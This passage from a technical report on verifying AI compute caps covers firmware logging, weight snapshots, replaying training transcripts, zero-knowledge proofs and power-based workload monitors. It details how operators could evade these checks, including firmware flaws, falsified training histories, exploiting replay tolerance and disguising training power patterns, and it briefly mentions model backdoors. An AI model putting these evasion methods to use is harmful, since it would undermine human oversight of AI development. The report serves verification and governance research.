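If inspectors notice only half of the chips that an operator has tampered with, the verifier needs about twice as many inspections to find a run on such chips. If inspectors notice one in ten, the verifier needs ten times as many, which for Chinchilla would mean more inspections each year than the operator has chips. No number of inspections is enough if the operator can tamper with chips without leaving a trace.

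Shavit's argument that tampering leaves marks applies best to physical attacks. A flaw in the firmware might let an operator switch off logging without opening the chip, and an inspector with a microscope would find nothing. An attacker may also work out a chip's secret key by measuring the chip's power use or timing, and then sign false logs. Baker and colleagues therefore require secure boot to reveal both physical and digital tampering.

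Such features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure computing technologies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that researchers had defeated every dedicated security module they could obtain.

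Breaking an iPhone's secure boot was common in the early 2010s, but known methods now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them in years. But AI chips have had much less outside testing. Baker and colleagues found that hardware companies rarely pay leading security laboratories to attack their products, and that buyers reward speed over security. Flaws in the silicon usually can't be fixed after manufacture, so correcting one could mean replacing millions of chips.

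Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, are especially doubtful about the current generation. They note that other researchers have reverse-engineered the H100's protected mode and broken it cheaply, and that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats it designs against. This exclusion makes commercial sense because NVIDIA built the mode to protect a customer's data from the cloud company that runs the server. Under a compute cap, however, the verifier suspects the party that has physical control of the chip.

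Ansari argues that the chips don't need to be tamper-proof. A government laboratory will probably defeat a few, but a forbidden run requires hundreds or thousands, and each one adds to the risk of discovery. The sensible standard is therefore that the operator can't alter large numbers of chips without leaving evidence, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show whether someone has broken them. This argument is sound for attacks that must be repeated on each chip, but a software flaw is different because an operator who finds one can use it on every chip with almost no extra effort.

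### Firmware from a colluding chipmaker

The chipmaker writes and signs the firmware, so a verifier has to trust the chipmaker or find some way to check the firmware. This would be a problem for an American verifier inspecting Huawei's chips or a Chinese verifier inspecting NVIDIA's. If the chipmaker built in a secret way to suspend logging, inspectors would find no tampering, because every chip would match its official design.

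Shavit recommends open-source designs for the root of trust, the part of the chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware, so that each side's experts can look for hidden functions. Two such designs are OpenTitan, which Google started, and Caliptra, which Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to use. Baker and colleagues add that the verifier must confirm that the open design controls the chip and isn't a decoy. They also suggest transferring the right to approve firmware from the chipmaker to the verifier by cancelling the chipmaker's keys.

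Laboratories can confirm that a chip matches its published design by removing its layers one by one and photographing each with an electron microscope. The industry already does this to investigate faults and patent disputes. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues propose speeding up the work by scanning only the security module or by dividing the layers among several copies of the chip.

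The method destroys the chip, which is affordable if the chipmaker has altered all its chips, because a handful of samples will reveal the change. It is a poor way to find a few altered chips among many. If the 18 chips needed for Chinchilla were the only altered ones out of 100,000, the laboratory would have to destroy about 12,000 for a 90% chance of finding one. Cameras and inspectors at the factory would probably be a cheaper way to prevent such alterations.

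Even if a chip's hardware has not been tampered with, malicious firmware may falsely report that it is genuine, because the firmware takes part in its own attestation. The verifier may therefore need to read the first piece of start-up code directly from the chip's memory with a microscope. Baker and colleagues expect these checks to be slow and expensive, and the checks would require chip companies to disclose designs they normally keep secret.

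### Finding the weights in memory

Besides weights, a chip's memory holds training data, intermediate results and the program, and their layout varies between programs. If the firmware copies the wrong region, the snapshot is useless as evidence.

Shavit proposes that the operator state where the weights are, and that the firmware save the compiled program along with them. The verifier could later compare this program with the operator's source code to determine where the program put the weights. In a stricter version, a server trusted by the verifier would have to approve each program before the chip could run it, as Apple does for iPhone apps. The verifier would then know where the program puts the weights before it runs, but would also gain some control over the operator's daily work, which many companies would resist.

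An operator might also disguise the weights as something else. Baker and colleagues would have the system software check whether the declared weights behave like weights, for instance whether the chips combine and update them at every step. They list this check as an unsolved research problem, even if the software is completely trustworthy.

Copying the entire memory would avoid the risk of choosing the wrong region, but it would make each snapshot much larger, and the verifier would still have to work out which part holds the model.

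### Scientific work and other exemptions

Even a small exemption for chips that do scientific work can matter. If the verifier exempts 1% of an operator's 100,000 H100s, the operator has 1,000 unlogged chips. At 40% utilisation, the operator could use them to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month, but not a cap of 10^26 FLOP in any practical time.

Shavit suggests narrowing the exemption by taking snapshots of every job and sorting them afterwards. Inference would be the easiest case, because the chip holds a finished model and the verifier can compare its weights with those of a declared model. The software that translates scientific programs into machine code could sign its output. Chips for teaching and small experiments could have slower links to each other, making them of little use for a large run, but the verifier would then need a way to confirm how an operator had connected them.

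Software can already classify computing jobs quite well when operators don't disguise them. Ansari reports that programs using power, network and memory measurements have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested these programs on disguised jobs. Even 95% accuracy may be too low for deciding which jobs to exempt. If the error rate were 5% for both training and scientific jobs, the software would wrongly exempt one training job in twenty and wrongly flag one scientific job in twenty.

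### The slowdown

The chips in a training run work in step, so when one of them pauses for a snapshot, the others may have to wait. Larger runs may therefore be interrupted more often. If 10,000 chips each take one snapshot every ten days, the run could pause about 1,000 times a day.

How much this matters depends on how long each pause lasts. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, and NVIDIA says the link between its Rubin chips and their host CPU runs at 1.8 terabytes per second. At a quarter of that speed, copying the entire memory would take about 0.6 seconds. A run on 10,000 chips would lose about 11 minutes a day, or 0.7% of its time, and a run on 100,000 chips would lose 7%. Copying only the weights would take less time. Shavit expects computing the hash to add little time if the firmware can use the AI chip's own processor.

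A 7% loss on a large cluster is expensive, and Shavit warns that operators will accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. The verifier can reduce the loss by taking fewer snapshots and inspecting more chips. With one snapshot every 50 days, the loss on 100,000 chips falls from 7% to about 1.5%. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, inspections rise from 75 to about 160 a year, which is clearly worthwhile. Under a threshold at Chinchilla's scale, they rise from 13,300 to 27,900 a year, and the extra inspections might cost more than the saved time is worth.

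### What chips can do in 2026

Current chips have many of the security features that logging would need, but none has the logging. According to Ansari, the H100 has secure boot, secret keys fused in at the factory, and attestation reports that another processor can check. It also has counters for operations and data traffic. Monfared and colleagues point out that whoever controls the server can reset or falsify these counters, and that the H100 lacks a log that its owner can't alter. Its firmware is also closed, so outsiders can't inspect it.

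Attestation is improving. The H100 generation could protect work on single chips but not on a large group of them, which is a severe limitation for checking a training run. NVIDIA describes Rubin as its first platform to extend this protection to a whole rack of 72 chips. The new Vera host CPU also supports it, unlike its predecessor, Grace. An NVIDIA talk at the CC Summit (2026) in June covered the difficulty of checking dozens of chips and network switches as one system. These accounts come from NVIDIA and concern protecting customers, not providing evidence against an owner who wants to cheat.

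| What the scheme needs | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unique identity and secret key in each chip | available on the H100 |
| Secure boot with signed firmware | available, but probably not secure against a state |
| Remote attestation | available for single H100s and for racks of Rubins |
| Open-source root of trust | designs exist, and several chipmakers have committed to Caliptra |
| Firmware that takes weight snapshots | proposal |
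| Log that the chip's owner cannot alter | missing from the H100 |
| Reliable way to find the weights in memory | unsolved |
| Physical inspection of chips | possible now |

Secure boot accepts any firmware that the chipmaker has signed, so NVIDIA could in principle send logging firmware to many chips already in use. Without a sealed log on the chip, the firmware would have to send each hash to an outside server. For chips that cannot attest to their firmware, Shavit suggests permanently attaching each one to a host CPU that can. Any of these measures would inherit the security flaws of the existing hardware.

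New hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in metering, a comparable mechanism, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, most operators would have such chips between 2032 and 2035.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes moving the logging to a separate "guarantee processor", which shares a sealed enclosure with one or more AI chips and signs records of what they do. Opening the enclosure erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chips. Engineers could design the small processor for security alone, without slowing development of the AI chips.

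The companion paper *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that verification needs only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, which is easier to build than one that resists it. Even so, according to Ansari, the designers expect high physical security to take several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its data were routed through a second processor.

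Both sides would also have to trust the technology. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that even the suspicion that someone has subverted the monitoring could undermine an agreement. States would then have to give each other full access to the work on their chips, or disconnect the chips and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Disconnecting them would stop forbidden training without relying on firmware, but it would also end the permitted uses that make the chips valuable.

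## Checking that a reported training history is true

A weight snapshot proves that a chip held part of a model at some moment, but not how much computation had gone into that model. A shard from the first day of training is hard to tell from one from the last day by inspection, because both are long lists of numbers. The verifier also doesn't know the weights on the other chips or how many other chips there were.

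The operator gives the verifier a transcript of the training that produced the snapshot of the model's weights. If the transcript is true, the verifier can use it to count the run's compute, because it contains the model's dimensions and every batch of data. But the operator writes the transcript and may lie. The crudest lie would be to claim that the snapshot contains random starting weights and that training had not yet begun.

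The verifier can't repeat the whole run, because that would take as much compute as the original and require the operator to reveal its data and weights. Shavit adds that the repeat would not match exactly, because small hardware effects make two runs of the same program diverge. Even a good match would not prove the reported history true, because the operator could have constructed a false transcript that leads to the snapshot.

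### Replaying part of the run

Shavit starts from a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed for two other purposes. One was to let a company prove that it had trained a model whose ownership someone disputed. The other was to let a customer check work that it had paid others to do. The method has five steps:

1. During training, the operator saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order of the data.
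2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random.
3. The verifier chooses some segments of the run, each lying between two neighbouring checkpoints that are k gradient steps apart.
4. For each segment, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps with the recorded data.
5. The verifier accepts the segment if the result is close enough to the later checkpoint.

"Close enough" means that

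‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the result of the replay and ε is the tolerance. The double bars stand for the distance between the two: the square root of the sum of the squared differences between all their weights. Under the formal definition in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a record is valid only if every recorded update passes such a test. A verifier who replays a sample can therefore conclude only that the record is probably valid.

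The method relies on training being hard to run backwards. A thief with a finished model would have to invent a believable path from random weights to that model, and Jia and colleagues calculate that working backwards takes at least as much computation as training. But Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Fang and colleagues (2022) later showed that false records can pass the original checks.

### What replay would cost for Chinchilla

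A verifier needs more than the weights to resume training from a checkpoint. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, typically keeps two running averages for each weight. If DeepMind saved these in 32-bit format, along with the 16-bit weights and their more precise 32-bit copy, each of Chinchilla's 70 billion weights would take 14 bytes, and one checkpoint would be about 980 gigabytes.

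Replaying 1% of the run would take 5.76 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 167 H100-days at 40% utilisation. If the operator divided the run into 4,500 segments of about 150 gradient steps each, 1% would be 45 segments. If 5% of the segments are false, the probability that 45 randomly chosen segments include at least one false one is about 1 − 0.95^45, or 90%.

Storing that many checkpoints would take about 4,400 terabytes. Storing a tenth as many would take 440 terabytes, but each segment would be ten times as long, so replaying 45 of them would repeat 10% of the run. The operator also has to keep transcripts of small runs, because without a transcript the verifier can't tell whether a snapshot came from a small run or a large one.

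The exact detection probability for N segments, of which k are false, and s replays is

P = 1 − [(N − k)/N] × [(N − k − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)].

The table applies this formula to Chinchilla's 4,500 segments and shows how many replays give a 90% chance of finding a false one.

| False segments | Replays needed | Share of the run repeated | H100-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (20%) | 11 | 0.2% | 41 |
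| 225 (5%) | 45 | 1% | 167 |
| 45 (1%) | 224 | 5% | 830 |
| 1 | 4,050 | 90% | 15,000 |

Replaying random segments of a transcript is a good way to find widespread falsehoods, but it will probably miss a single false segment, which can hide a great deal of training. If a transcript jumps once from a lightly trained model to a heavily trained one, every other segment may be genuine, including those after the jump, and replaying genuine segments reveals nothing.

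A jump of this kind would show up as an unusually large change in the weights, so Jia and colleagues prioritize the segments with the largest changes. Shavit suggests that the operator disclose the distance between neighbouring checkpoints so that the verifier can decide which segments to check.

In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested a similar approach on fine-tuning done by an outside provider. Their auditor ranks the training steps by the reported changes in the model's error and weights, then picks most of the steps to replay from the top 15%. They planted false steps in some runs and calculated how many steps the auditor would have to replay for a 90% chance of including at least one false one. When the false steps used four times the agreed learning rate (the setting that scales each weight change), the ranking cut audit time by 49% in one case and 67% in another.

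When the provider had skipped some weight updates instead, none of the false steps ranked in the top 15%, and the audit took 38% longer than with purely random choices. Xia and colleagues also used their knowledge of which steps were false to set the number of replays, and a real auditor would not have that knowledge. It therefore seems sensible to replay some steps where the weights change most and choose the rest at random.

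### A stricter test for a compute cap

Proof-of-Learning guards against people who want to appear to have done more training than they did, but an operator under a compute cap wants to appear to have done less. The operator also knows the true history of the run, including all the intermediate weights, whereas someone who stole the model has only the finished version. The operator may be willing to use more compute to fake a transcript than it used for the training, so a guarantee that faking takes as much compute as training would not deter it.

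Shavit therefore defines a stricter standard, Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It consists of rules that the operator follows while training and reporting, and a test that the verifier applies to the transcript. The test has to meet three conditions:

- It accepts a true transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- It takes at most a time J to run.
- No method that takes less than a time F can produce a false transcript that passes with a probability above 1 − δ₂.

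A transcript counts as false if its data or settings differ from the real ones by more than an agreed amount. The verifier wants J as small as possible and F as large as possible.

Faking a training history would have to take far more compute than the training itself to deter a big operator. Even if a convincing fake took ten times as much compute as Chinchilla's training, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could produce it in less than two days. If those chips are monitored, they will also take snapshots of the faking, which the operator will have to explain. An operator with hidden chips could avoid this problem by using them to produce the fake.

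Shavit has no test that provably meets this standard and leaves finding one to future research. That may take a long time, since even the known solutions to Proof-of-Learning, an easier problem, are still heuristic.

Shavit's intuition, offered without proof, is that making a false transcript match a snapshot of one chip's shard would be about as hard as making it match a whole model. The layers around the shard have to supply it with the right inputs and gradients at every step, so the false transcript would need a believable history for them too.

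The operator must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will apply, which gives the verifier a clear advantage. Shavit suggests that verifiers build up secret collections of tests, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear activity. An operator might then hesitate to submit a fake transcript even if it passes every published test. It is hard to estimate how much this would deter cheating, and a treaty partner may object to secret methods.

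### Commitments made before training

Some false transcripts become much harder to construct if the operator has to make commitments before the run begins. The simplest rule would require the operator to generate the starting weights by putting a short number, called a seed, into a public random-number generator. The verifier could then generate weights from the same seed and compare them with those the operator reported.

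This rule stops an operator from passing off trained weights as random starting weights, because practically no seed would produce trained weights. It also stops an operator from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. Without it, an operator could report Chinchilla as six runs of less than 10^23 FLOP each. Fine-tuning legitimately starts from trained weights, so the rule would need an exception for operators who name the earlier model and supply its transcript too.

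The check is stronger if the operator also commits to the settings and the ordered training data. The chip's firmware would log a hash of them at the start of the run, which proves that they existed before any later snapshot. At that point, the operator doesn't know what weights the run will produce or when the firmware will record them, so it can't choose false data that lead to the right snapshot.

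This works for ordinary training on a fixed collection of text, but Shavit sees no obvious way to extend it to reinforcement learning, because the operator can't commit to data that the model hasn't generated yet. The operator could commit to the starting model, the tasks and the scoring program, which would determine the data if every computation were exactly repeatable. Those commitments would not be enough when the model learns by interacting with people or websites, because the verifier can't reproduce their responses.

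Accidents also complicate such commitments. The developers of Open-1B, a language model released in 2026, took 29.5 days to complete 27.8 days of training because they had to fix failures and other engineering problems. An operator can state in advance what it will do when a chip fails, but it can't predict every repair. The verifier would have to allow dated amendments to the commitment and check that each one is plausible.

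### Why an honest replay can differ

Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision and round the result of almost every operation, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can affect the total. In a format that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the chip adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

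A large matrix multiplication contains many such sums. A GPU divides them among thousands of parallel lanes, and different models of chip combine the partial results in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, describe three further causes of disagreement:

- Some chips multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others use two operations and round twice.
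- Some chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while others keep them.
- Each platform has its own random-number generator, so the same seed can produce different numbers.

Most of these differences are tiny, but they can grow over a segment because each gradient step starts from the result of the previous one. To avoid rejecting honest operators, the verifier has to set ε higher than the normal difference between two honest runs, so any change to the record that stays below ε will pass. Xia and colleagues warn that an adversary could combine many such changes into a larger shift in the model.

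How much this matters depends on what the rule forbids. Donaghy and colleagues worry about backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone can train into a model with only a few examples. Such a small change to the data could easily fit within the tolerance. To evade a compute cap, an operator has to hide a large share of the run's work, which probably requires much bigger changes to the transcript. But nobody seems to have measured how much unreported compute would fit within a given tolerance, and a verifier would need that figure before relying on approximate replays.

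### Making replays exact

If a replay matches the original bit for bit, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero. The verifier can also hash the replayed shard and compare it directly with the hash in the chip's log. If the replay is only approximate, the operator has to produce the original shard, because even slightly different weights produce completely different hashes.

Earlier work came close to fully verifying a reported training history. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed proof-of-training-data, which Donaghy and colleagues group with Proof-of-Learning as a heuristic that gives only a probable answer. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) controlled variation between hardware so that an auditor could repeat the training. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), that scheme relies on a third party with the means to repeat it.

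Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further with Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of the training data, the order of every addition, and the order in which the chips combined their results. They also chose one way of rounding and made each random number depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence. Anyone can repeat a single step of the run on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and get the same bits as the original 48 H100s.

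One project has published the data and code for its training run, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash for each of the roughly 81,000 steps. Repeating the whole run on one ordinary computer is impractical, so its developers want many volunteers to check individual steps. A commercial operator wouldn't publish its data, but a verifier could do the same calculations in a secure facility.

The main drawback is speed. On 48 H100s, Open-1B's software processed tokens about five times more slowly than a well-optimised standard program, not counting the time spent hashing the model after every step. Judging by the figures, it was nearly seven times slower with hashing included. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing time by moving that work from the host processor to the AI chip.

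Part of the speed came from using 8-bit whole numbers for much of the calculation. With the 16-bit format that large models commonly use, the reproducible software was 12.2 times slower than the standard program on eight chips. The 8-bit format also made the model worse, with a final loss about 0.2 higher than that of the same model trained with the standard program. For comparison, the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues puts Gopher's loss only 0.05 above Chinchilla's, although the figures come from different data.

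At a fivefold slowdown, repeating Chinchilla's training on a thousand H100s would take almost three months instead of 17 days. The slowdown would affect the original run as well as the replay, because the verifier can reproduce the results exactly only if the operator computed them in a reproducible way. Few companies would accept that for a large model unless their competitors had to do the same.

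Exact replay has much less overhead if the verifier uses the same type of chip and the same software as the operator. Xia and colleagues did this for fine-tuning and reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with recording took between 13.4% and 49.9% longer than normal, depending on the length of the text passages. Nearly all of the extra time came from making the chip's calculations repeatable. Computing hashes and saving checkpoints added less than 1%.

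In the main demonstration, the provider sealed the record of a 100-step run before the auditor chose ten steps at random to check. The record contained three planted falsehoods. The auditor accepted the first seven sampled steps and rejected the eighth, because the provider had reported that the weights did not change, but they changed when the auditor replayed the step. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

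These tests used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They don't show what resources exact replay would require for a run that trains all of a model's weights on thousands of chips. The auditor also saw the provider's data and model, which most operators would not accept under a treaty.

Still, a slowdown of 13% to 50% is far more practical than one of 400%, which suggests that the verifier should buy the same chips as the operator instead of requiring calculations that work on any machine. The verifier might also be able to imitate the operator's chips in software. Xia and colleagues mention Hawkeye, a 2026 system by Badash and colleagues that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. If this can be extended to a whole training step, the operator could train at closer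 to normal speed, but the verifier's replays would probably be slow.

Exact replay doesn't establish how much computation the operator performed in total, because the same chips might have done other work between the recorded steps. Xia and colleagues point out that a successful audit shows only that the checked segments agree with the sealed record. A slow, reproducible run makes other work harder to rule out, because it leaves more of the chips' capacity free. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence of what the chips did, such as recordings of their network traffic.

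### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, an operator could use one to prove to a verifier, without revealing the weights or data, that it had trained a model exactly as declared. This would require neither a replay of the training nor a facility that both sides trust. However, the proofs take far too long to produce for a large training run.

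Liang and colleagues compare several systems, three of which prove something about the training process. zkPoT handles logistic regression (a simple statistical model), while Kaizen and ZKAudit handle small image-recognition networks. Liang and colleagues' own system, zkLLMPoT, works for language models but proves only how the finished model performs. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that they can prove the process of fine-tuning a language model, as long as only small added components change.

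| System | Parameters | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | about 1,000 | the training process | 600 s, plus 3,690 s to commit to the data |
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million | one training step | 328 s |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | one training step | 882 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | small added components only | one fine-tuning step | 17 to 31 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | performance of the finished model | 41 to 59 s |
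| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | performance of the finished model | 131 s |

Chinchilla's training took at least 620,000 steps. If each step took 882 seconds to prove, as it did with Kaizen, proving them all would take more than 17 years of machine time. The real time would be far longer, because Kaizen's figure is for a network about 7,000 times smaller than Chinchilla, and each of Chinchilla's steps processed millions of tokens. Many machines could work in parallel, but the proofs would still require much more computation than the training.

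The figures from Akgül and colleagues look much better, but their method freezes almost all the model's weights, which greatly reduces what the proof has to cover. The method might help enforce a rule about fine-tuning, but it is of little use for a large run that trains every weight from scratch.

With zkLLMPoT, the operator commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses some text, so the operator can't adjust the model to suit the test. The operator then proves how well the model predicts that text. Liang and colleagues calculated their proving times by adding up separate measurements of each type of operation, so a complete proof may take somewhat longer. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover the training.

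zkLLMPoT is unsuitable for checking a compute cap directly because a model's performance is a poor guide to its training compute, as Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate. The system could help with rules that limit what a model can do, provided the verifier knows which models exist. Otherwise, an operator with a forbidden model could commit to a weaker one.

Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful for small parts of the check. Shavit suggests using them to prove the distance between two checkpoints when the verifier knows only their hashes. The verifier could then look for suspicious jumps without seeing any weights, and run the compute-intensive replays only on the segments where it finds them.

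### A cluster that both sides trust

Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for whole training runs, so Shavit proposes doing the replays on a separate cluster of chips that both parties trust. The verifier must be confident that the cluster computes correctly, and the operator that its data, weights and code will not leak. To prevent leaks, the cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together.

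Since the verifier already has the hashes of the transcripts, a check would proceed as follows:

1. The verifier chooses the segments to replay and gives the cluster their hashes.
2. The operator brings the corresponding checkpoints, data and settings to the cluster.
3. The cluster hashes these files and confirms that they match what the operator reported.
4. The cluster replays the segments and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints and the chips' snapshots.
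5. The cluster reports only whether the operator has passed or failed.

A transcript that fails verification would lead to an investigation. If the transcript passes, the verifier can use the same cluster to check whether the run followed the rules, for instance by counting its FLOP or testing the final model.

A single pass-or-fail result reveals very little about the operator's secrets, but the verifier could design its programs to extract information over many checks. The operator would therefore want to inspect the programs first, which conflicts with Shavit's suggestion that verifiers keep some of their tests secret. Strictly limiting the number of results might be an acceptable compromise.

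For Chinchilla, 45 replays would require the operator to bring about 90 terabytes of checkpoints to the cluster, or half that if the replays are exact and the cluster can compare hashes at the end of each segment. The replays would occupy 167 H100s for a day. Both amounts are modest compared with what the run itself required.

Checking everything a large operator does is a much bigger task. To replay 1% of the work of 100,000 H100s, a trusted cluster needs about 1,000 H100s running continuously. In a month, those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed cap. Both sides therefore have as much reason to suspect this cluster as any other data center, and they need to watch what it does between checks.

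The cluster also has to match the operator's hardware. Shavit recommends a separate cluster for each type of AI chip to reduce differences between replays, and the evidence from exact replay supports this. An operator that uses NVIDIA, Google and Huawei chips would need three clusters. Each side would also have to trust chips that may come from the other's country, which raises the same fear of hidden functions as the logging firmware does.

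Shavit considers such clusters a serious challenge to maintain and suggests moving most of the computation back to the operator. The verifier could ask for details that the operator had not stored, such as additional checkpoints within one segment, each with a slightly lower loss than the last. An operator with a true transcript could recompute them in its own data center, while one with a false transcript might be unable to produce a consistent answer. The trusted cluster would only have to check the answers, so it could be much smaller. Shavit proposes this as a direction for research and does not work out a method.

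## Monitoring declared data centers without trusting their chips

Replaying parts of a training run can show that the operator's record is true, but not that the chips did nothing else. Weight snapshots could show this too, but only if the verifier trusts firmware inside chips that the operator controls and that a rival country may have designed. A verifier who doesn't trust the firmware can put instruments around the chips instead.

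Baker and colleagues see two main advantages in monitoring a data center with separate instruments. The operator can keep its existing chips, because technicians can add a power meter or a network tap (a device that copies the data passing through a cable) to a finished data center. The instruments can also be much simpler than an AI chip, and their makers can put security ahead of speed. The operator will still worry that an instrument contains a hidden spying function, so both sides would have to agree on an open design, scan the delivered devices and dismantle a random sample.

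The drawback is lower precision, because the verifier has to infer what the chips did from its outward effects. Baker and colleagues expect that keeping the margin of error small may require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. If the verifier's estimate of total computation is uncertain by 5%, the operator of a cluster of 100,000 H100s could hide about 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month. That is five times the lowest proposed cap, but a twentieth of a cap at 10^26.

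Researchers have worked on three methods: classifying the chips' work from readings such as power use, recording fingerprints of a cluster's traffic, and limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips.

### Classifying work from power, memory and utilisation

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and the two use power and memory in different patterns over time. A classifier can be trained on labelled examples to tell these patterns apart.

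Earlier classifiers worked well on ordinary jobs, but their developers had not systematically tested them on disguised ones. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) set out to do this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine readings from each chip once a second, including its power draw, temperature, memory use and utilisation (the share of time the chip is busy). Taking these readings does not measurably slow the chip, and none of them contains the model's weights or data.

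They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 different jobs on 9 models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The rest included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. Their classifier combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts the readings with a series of yes-or-no tests.

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second periods it judged. It recognised 98.9% of the training periods and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the examples it learned from, the classifier was still at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary jobs run on that model.

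The classifier relies heavily on how the readings change over time. A simpler test would look only at how much arithmetic a job does per byte it moves to or from memory. By that measure, 101 of 286 non-training jobs fell within the range typical of training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and refitting the classifier to catch it. They tried 20 families of disguise, and the classifier caught every disguise it had been fitted to. A real verifier would also face new disguises, so they left one family at a time out of the fitting and tested the classifier on it. On average it detected 92.2% of the disguised training, but for five families it detected less than 90%. Two families were designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. It detected 43% of one, its lowest rate for any family, and 87% of the other.

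This suggests that a verifier should keep its classifier secret, although an operator will want to know what any program in its data center does. The results are more encouraging for training spread over several GPUs, which matters because a large run needs many chips. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training in those tests. However, the tests used at most eight GPUs in a single server.

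All these results assume that the operator can't falsify the readings, which come from the chip's own counters. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a real system would need tamper-resistant counters, signed transmission of the readings, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. The verifier would therefore still have to trust the chip.

An external meter avoids that problem. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari also measured power at the wall socket. For ordinary jobs, the wall readings rose and fell with those from the GPU's counters. For some disguised jobs, the wall meter registered heavy activity on the host processor that the GPU's counters had missed.

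### Measuring power outside the chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of a single H200 and recorded the declared work, which consisted of inference and idle time. He fitted the monitor to these recordings rather than to examples of forbidden work, and it raised an alarm whenever the current stopped resembling them. In a test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

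The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for more than eight of those hours, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is very uncertain. The model had 168 million parameters, about 1/400 as many as Chinchilla. Kimpson did not test disguises tailored to the monitor.

The main weakness is the reference recording. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of declared work, the monitor will raise alarms almost constantly when that work runs, so the mistake will be obvious. Other mistakes give no sign that anything is wrong. In one test, Kimpson set the alarm level using a kind of work that was missing from the monitor's model of normal activity. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. If training gets into the reference recording, the monitor can fail in the same way.

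Inspectors therefore have to watch the recording being made and later run known training jobs to test the alarm. Kimpson warns that a faulty monitor may pass this test and still miss training that looks more like inference. The recording should also cover several days, because monitoring based on a single day's recording flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was on for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared scientific-style computing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation.

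A single meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. The chips in a large training run calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar that can follow this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

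Only one of the eight tested ways of hiding the rhythm worked well. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

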